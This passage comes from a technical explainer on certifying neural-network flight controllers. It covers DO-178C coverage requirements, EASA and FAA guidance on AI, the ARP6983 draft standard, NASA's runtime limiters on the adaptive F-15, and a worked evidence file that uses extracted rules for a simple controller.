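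Finally, the network must stay the same. If training changes the first weight of the one-input controller from 1 to a, then u = ax in the specified range and the next drop is (1 − 0.5a)x + w. The invariant holds for any a from 1 to 2 but fails at 0.99. For a controller that learns in flight, the proof would have to cover every value the weights may take. Networks with internal memory need a further step because their output depends on past inputs as well as current ones. Marzari and colleagues describe the main difficulty as working out which memory states can arise, and existing methods tend either to include impossible states or to become too slow.

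## What do certification rules ask for, and where do extracted rules count?

A proof or test helps get a controller approved only if an authority accepts it as evidence that the controller meets a requirement. For ordinary airborne software, the main source of those requirements is DO-178C, a standard from the American aviation standards body RTCA, whose European equivalent is ED-12C. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept the standard as a way to show that software meets their regulations. The industry has not yet finished an equivalent standard for learned components.

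### How engineers certify ordinary airborne software

DO-178C assumes that people decide what the software must do before they write it. The process has six main steps:

1. Safety engineers work out how serious a failure could be and assign a level, from A (catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety).
2. Developers refine the system's requirements into software requirements detailed enough to code from.
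3. They record links from each requirement to its code and tests, and from the code back to the requirements.
4. They write tests from the requirements, using both normal inputs and abnormal ones.
5. They measure which parts of the code those tests execute. This measure is called *structural coverage*.
6. They explain any code that the tests did not reach.

The required coverage depends on the level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

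For example, a monitor might switch to a fallback controller if the sensor works and either the nose has dropped more than 2 degrees or the pilot has pressed a button. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Sensor works | Drop above 2 | Button pressed | Monitor switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

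The first two tests differ only in the sensor, the first and third only in the drop, and the last two only in the button.

Engineers find unintended behaviour in the sixth step. If the tests miss some code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. Developers who add a requirement that doesn't come from the system requirements must label it a *derived requirement* and pass it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a hazard.

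### Where the process fails for a network

The industry's gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI. A later summary from the same standards group, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gives two main reasons: people cannot directly understand the design of a complex model, and they cannot trace the details that training produced back to functional needs.

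| Step in DO-178C | What happens with a trained network | What extracted rules could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Examples define much of the intended behaviour | Little, because rules describe what the network does and not what it should do |
| Links to code | No requirement leads to a particular weight | Links between requirements and the rules for the same inputs |
| Tests from requirements | They work inside the specified range | Boundaries for tests outside it |
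| Structural coverage | A few inputs execute all the code | A list of distinct behaviours to test |
| Explaining unreached code | No unreached code remains | Rules that no requirement explains |

Storing the weights as data does not avoid the problem. DO-178C lets developers keep adjustable values in a separate file, but they must verify that each value is correct, and nobody knows the correct value of any individual weight. In their 2002 guide for NASA's flight controller, Mackall and colleagues limited code verification to the program that runs the network, excluding training, but asked engineers to check that the trained weights stay unchanged when loaded into the aircraft.

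Extracted rules could restore structural coverage more directly than any other certification step. A program for the one-input controller, u = ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2), needs only one decision, which it applies to both units: if the unit's sum is above zero, output the sum, and otherwise output zero. At x = 1 the two sums are 1 and −1, so a single test produces both outcomes. The decision has only one condition, so the same test also satisfies MC/DC. The test therefore achieves complete coverage without revealing that the command becomes negative above x = 3.

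The controller's exact rules can also be written as a program:

- If x is at most 0, then u = 0.
- Otherwise, if x is at most 2, then u = x.
- Otherwise, u = 6 − 2x.

Tests for the specified range of 0 to 2 never execute the last line. Coverage analysis would flag it, and the engineer would find no requirement for it.

DO-178C measures test coverage of the installed software, so an authority could fairly object to coverage measured on extracted rules unless engineers install the rules themselves or prove that they match the network at every input. If the rules are only approximate, tests that cover them completely could still miss some of the network's behaviour.

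Installing the rules still leaves the problem of traceability. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah has thousands of nodes, and few requirements would explain why a node splits at one value rather than another. Developers could call each split a derived requirement, but safety engineers would then have to review thousands of them.

More testing cannot replace the missing links at the highest level. Clavière and colleagues cite a typical requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below 10^−9 per flight hour. By the 3/N rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Developers of ordinary software don't test for that long either, and rely on a disciplined development process instead. Clavière and colleagues concluded that engineers should prove the safety of the whole closed loop instead of trying to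 specify the network separately.

### What EASA asks of learned systems

EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the user. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. A learned controller that moves control surfaces under a pilot's supervision would fall under Level 2.

Much of EASA's guidance depends on the *operational design domain* (ODD), the range of conditions in which the designers intend a learned component to work. For the one-input controller, it would be the specified range of 0 to 2. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests that applicants divide the domain into *hypercubes*, boxes with one dimension for each parameter, and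 assess how much data there is and how stable the model is across them.

Dividing each of the seven inputs in the NASA flight data into five intervals would give 78,125 boxes. Exact rules could make the stability check easier, because if a single linear law applies throughout a box, the largest and smallest outputs are at its corners. For example, if u = 2a − b and both a and b are between 0 and 0.1, the output ranges from −0.1 to 0.2, and more tests inside the box cannot find values outside that range.

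The boxes end at the edge of the domain, though, so they provide no evidence about x = 4. Outside the domain, safety depends on detecting that the system has left it and on what happens next. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how operators will detect unexpected behaviour. Extracted rules could help answer the first two questions because they describe what the controller would do outside its domain.

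Applicants have to work out much of this themselves. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed a method for defining these domains because developers had no further guidance.

EASA expects the level of explanation to suit the safety and operational context. A few box rules might satisfy an engineer at the authority, but a pilot with a few seconds to react could not use them. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace ran a joint study of formal methods, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing.

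EASA has not yet turned this guidance into binding rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, partly in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

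In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds guidance on Level 3 systems and on reinforcement learning, which produced many of the controllers described earlier. The 2024 version assumes that developers freeze the model before approval, so it does not cover a controller that learns in flight.

### The joint industry standard and the FAA

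The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It treats one or more models and their data processing as a single unit. Requirements for the whole system determine the performance, data quality and development process this unit needs.

In the August 2025 draft, SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of the standard to supervised learning that ends before use, and to components at level C or below. The standard would not cover a controller that could cause the loss of an aircraft, because that controller would need a higher level. It also would not cover NASA's DCS, which learned in flight, or a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

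The drafting group also equates safety with performance against set thresholds and accepted errors. This suits an estimator with an accuracy requirement, such as the Airbus helicopter network. It is less useful for unspecified inputs, because they have no intended output against which to measure error.

The group aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

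The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing and needs continued assurance. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and draw on industry standards. The roadmap sets out principles but no detailed objectives for the operational design domain, data coverage or formal methods, so applicants could not use it as a checklist the way they can use EASA's concept paper.

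### How road-vehicle standards treat unknown hazards

The automotive standard ISO 21448 directly addresses unforeseen situations. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than by a broken part. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

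The reversal in the one-input controller is an unknown hazard until rule extraction reveals it. A monitor or retraining can then remove the hazard. Classifying hazards as known or unknown fits learned controllers better than DO-178C's search for unexplained code, because the fault lies in how the controller responds to a situation and not in any line of its program.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends safety work to the whole life cycle of AI in road vehicles. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes general methods for the development stage but contains no mandatory requirements.

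### How NASA cleared the adaptive F-15

NASA flew a network that learned in flight long before any of these documents existed. The second version of its adaptive controller used a network other than the DCS to correct a conventional controller's commands. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) describes how the team prepared it for flight.

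The team tried to prove that the controller was stable, using Lyapunov methods, which look for an energy-like quantity that never grows. The attempt was inconclusive. The network also ran on a single computer with no backup, while the conventional controller ran on four. The engineers therefore assumed that any signal from the network's computer could jump to its extreme value at any moment, and limited the damage this could do:

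- The test aircraft flew below Mach 0.95.
- No manoeuvre could exceed 80% of the structural load limit.
- A failure or a change of mode could jolt the aircraft by at most 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.
- One monitor estimated the loads at 40 places on the airframe and disconnected the network if any exceeded its design limit.
- Another monitor, the *floating limiter*, restricted how quickly the network's corrections could change.

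The floating limiter places a window around the network's current correction. Inside the window, the correction can change at the maximum permitted rate. At the edge, it can move only as fast as the window, which drifts slowly. Suppose the window extends one unit either way and drifts by half a unit per second. If the network's correction jumps from 0 to 3, the limited correction rises quickly to 1 and then by half a unit each second. A counter runs while the correction is at the edge, and if this lasts too long, the system fades back to conventional control over one second.

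This limiter cannot distinguish a faulty correction from a correct one if both grow slowly, so it also has a fixed outer range. The loads monitor catches some of the harm that a slow error could cause. Both monitors ran 80 times a second on the four-channel flight computers. Engineers could change the monitors' settings through a data file, but the adaptive mode stayed locked if the file's checksum, a number used to detect accidental changes, did not match.

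The team also examined the network's design diagrams, tested it with out-of-range inputs and simulated its worst errors to check that the jolts stayed within limits. In flight, the floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. Burken and Larson conclude that verification and validation for the project consisted of limiting the size of the signals from the network's computer. The clearance therefore depended mainly on these limits and less on the analysis of the network.

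Extracted rules would have added little to that argument, since it already covered any output from the network. They might have helped the team predict when the limiter would trip. The argument requires a conventional controller that can fly the aircraft alone. NASA only simulated the failures, so the airframe was sound, but after real damage, disconnecting the network could remove the corrections the pilot needs most. NASA was also clearing one research aircraft for test flights, which is a much smaller step than certifying a type that will carry passengers.

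### How much weight should extracted rules carry?

No published certification or flight approval appears to have relied on extracted rules. Burken and Larson do not list rule extraction among their verification and validation tasks. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve AI first for runway overrun warnings and then for traffic detection, neither of which involves steering the aircraft.

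Extracted rules can provide some evidence for certification because they describe the controller in the same terms as its requirements, so a reviewer can compare the two. Exact rules also make it easier to argue that the controller behaves predictably, which is one of Kurd and Kelly's safety goals. If a rule reveals a fault, running the controller on one input can confirm the fault, so the rule needs little further support.

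Once engineers have a property to prove, a verifier can check it on the network itself, so the proof doesn't need the extracted rules. But outside the specified range, engineers may need the rules to work out which property to write.

The objection that a clean set of rules can create false confidence is harder to answer. The sampled rule u = x matched the one-input controller perfectly between 0 and 2 but did not show the reversal. Exact rules avoid this error, but a large network can have too many for any reviewer to read.

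The extraction program may also contain faults. DO-178C requires developers to show that a tool is reliable if they use it in place of a required check and nobody verifies its output. This process is called *tool qualification*. EASA proposes a similar principle for AI-based tools. If a separate verifier confirms every extracted rule against the network, the extraction program may not need qualification, but the verifier probably will.

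Confirming each extracted rule does not show that the list is complete. An extraction program could omit the rule for x above 2 and still produce only true rules. Engineers who want to claim that no unspecified region remains must therefore also check that the rules cover every input the interface allows.

A reasonable policy would be to treat a rule as evidence of a problem once a test of the controller on one input confirms it, but as evidence of safety only after a proof covers every input that meets the rule's conditions. Rules could then be one part of a larger certification case. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that found no certification method sufficient for every level of criticality. Formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural restrictions each met only some of the objectives.

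### An evidence file for one region

The one-input controller illustrates what engineers might submit. Suppose gusts can add as much as 1.5 degrees per step, the sensor interface can deliver drops of up to 10 degrees, and the aircraft's nose must never drop more than 4 degrees below its target. Each command normally reduces the drop by half its value, but engineers know only that this fraction lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

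| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version numbers and checksums of the weights and the monitor |
| Region | Measured drop x above 2 and up to 10 |
| Existing requirement | None |
| Extracted rule | u = 6 − 2x |
| Check against the network | Exact, because both units are on throughout the region; u falls from 2 to −14 |
| Reachability | Starting at x = 2, two gusts of 1.5 take the drop to 2.5 and then 3.5, where the command is reversed |
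| Decision | Add a derived requirement that u must equal the measured drop in this region; install a monitor that switches to the fallback u = x above 2 |
| Proof for the changed system | With an accurate sensor, the drop never exceeds 3.34 |
| Tests | Run the monitor and fallback on the flight computer at x = 1.99, 2, 2.01, 3 and 10; simulate constant gusts of 1.5 with the weakest commands |
| Remaining risk | Sensor readings that are too low; gusts above 1.5 |

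The proof is short. The network and the fallback both give u = x for drops above zero, so the command does not jump when the monitor switches. With the weakest commands and the strongest gusts, the next drop is

x' = 0.55x + 1.5.

If x is at most 3.34, then x' is at most 0.55 × 3.34 + 1.5 = 3.337, so the drop cannot pass 3.34. In the simulation, the drop should rise from 2 to about 3.33 in ten steps. A different result would point to an error in the proof, the simulator or the monitor.

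If the sensor reads d degrees too low, the same calculation gives a worst drop of about 3.34 + d. The drop therefore stays within the limit of 4 if the error is no more than 0.66 degrees. For larger errors, the system needs a second sensor or another way to detect the fault. Readings that are too high can push the nose above its target, where the controller makes no correction, so the engineers need a separate file for negative values of x.

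The safety engineers would have to decide whether the remaining sensor faults and stronger gusts are rare enough to accept. Retraining the network, replacing the sensor or changing how the aircraft responds to commands would invalidate at least part of the file, and they would have to repeat the affected checks before the next flight.
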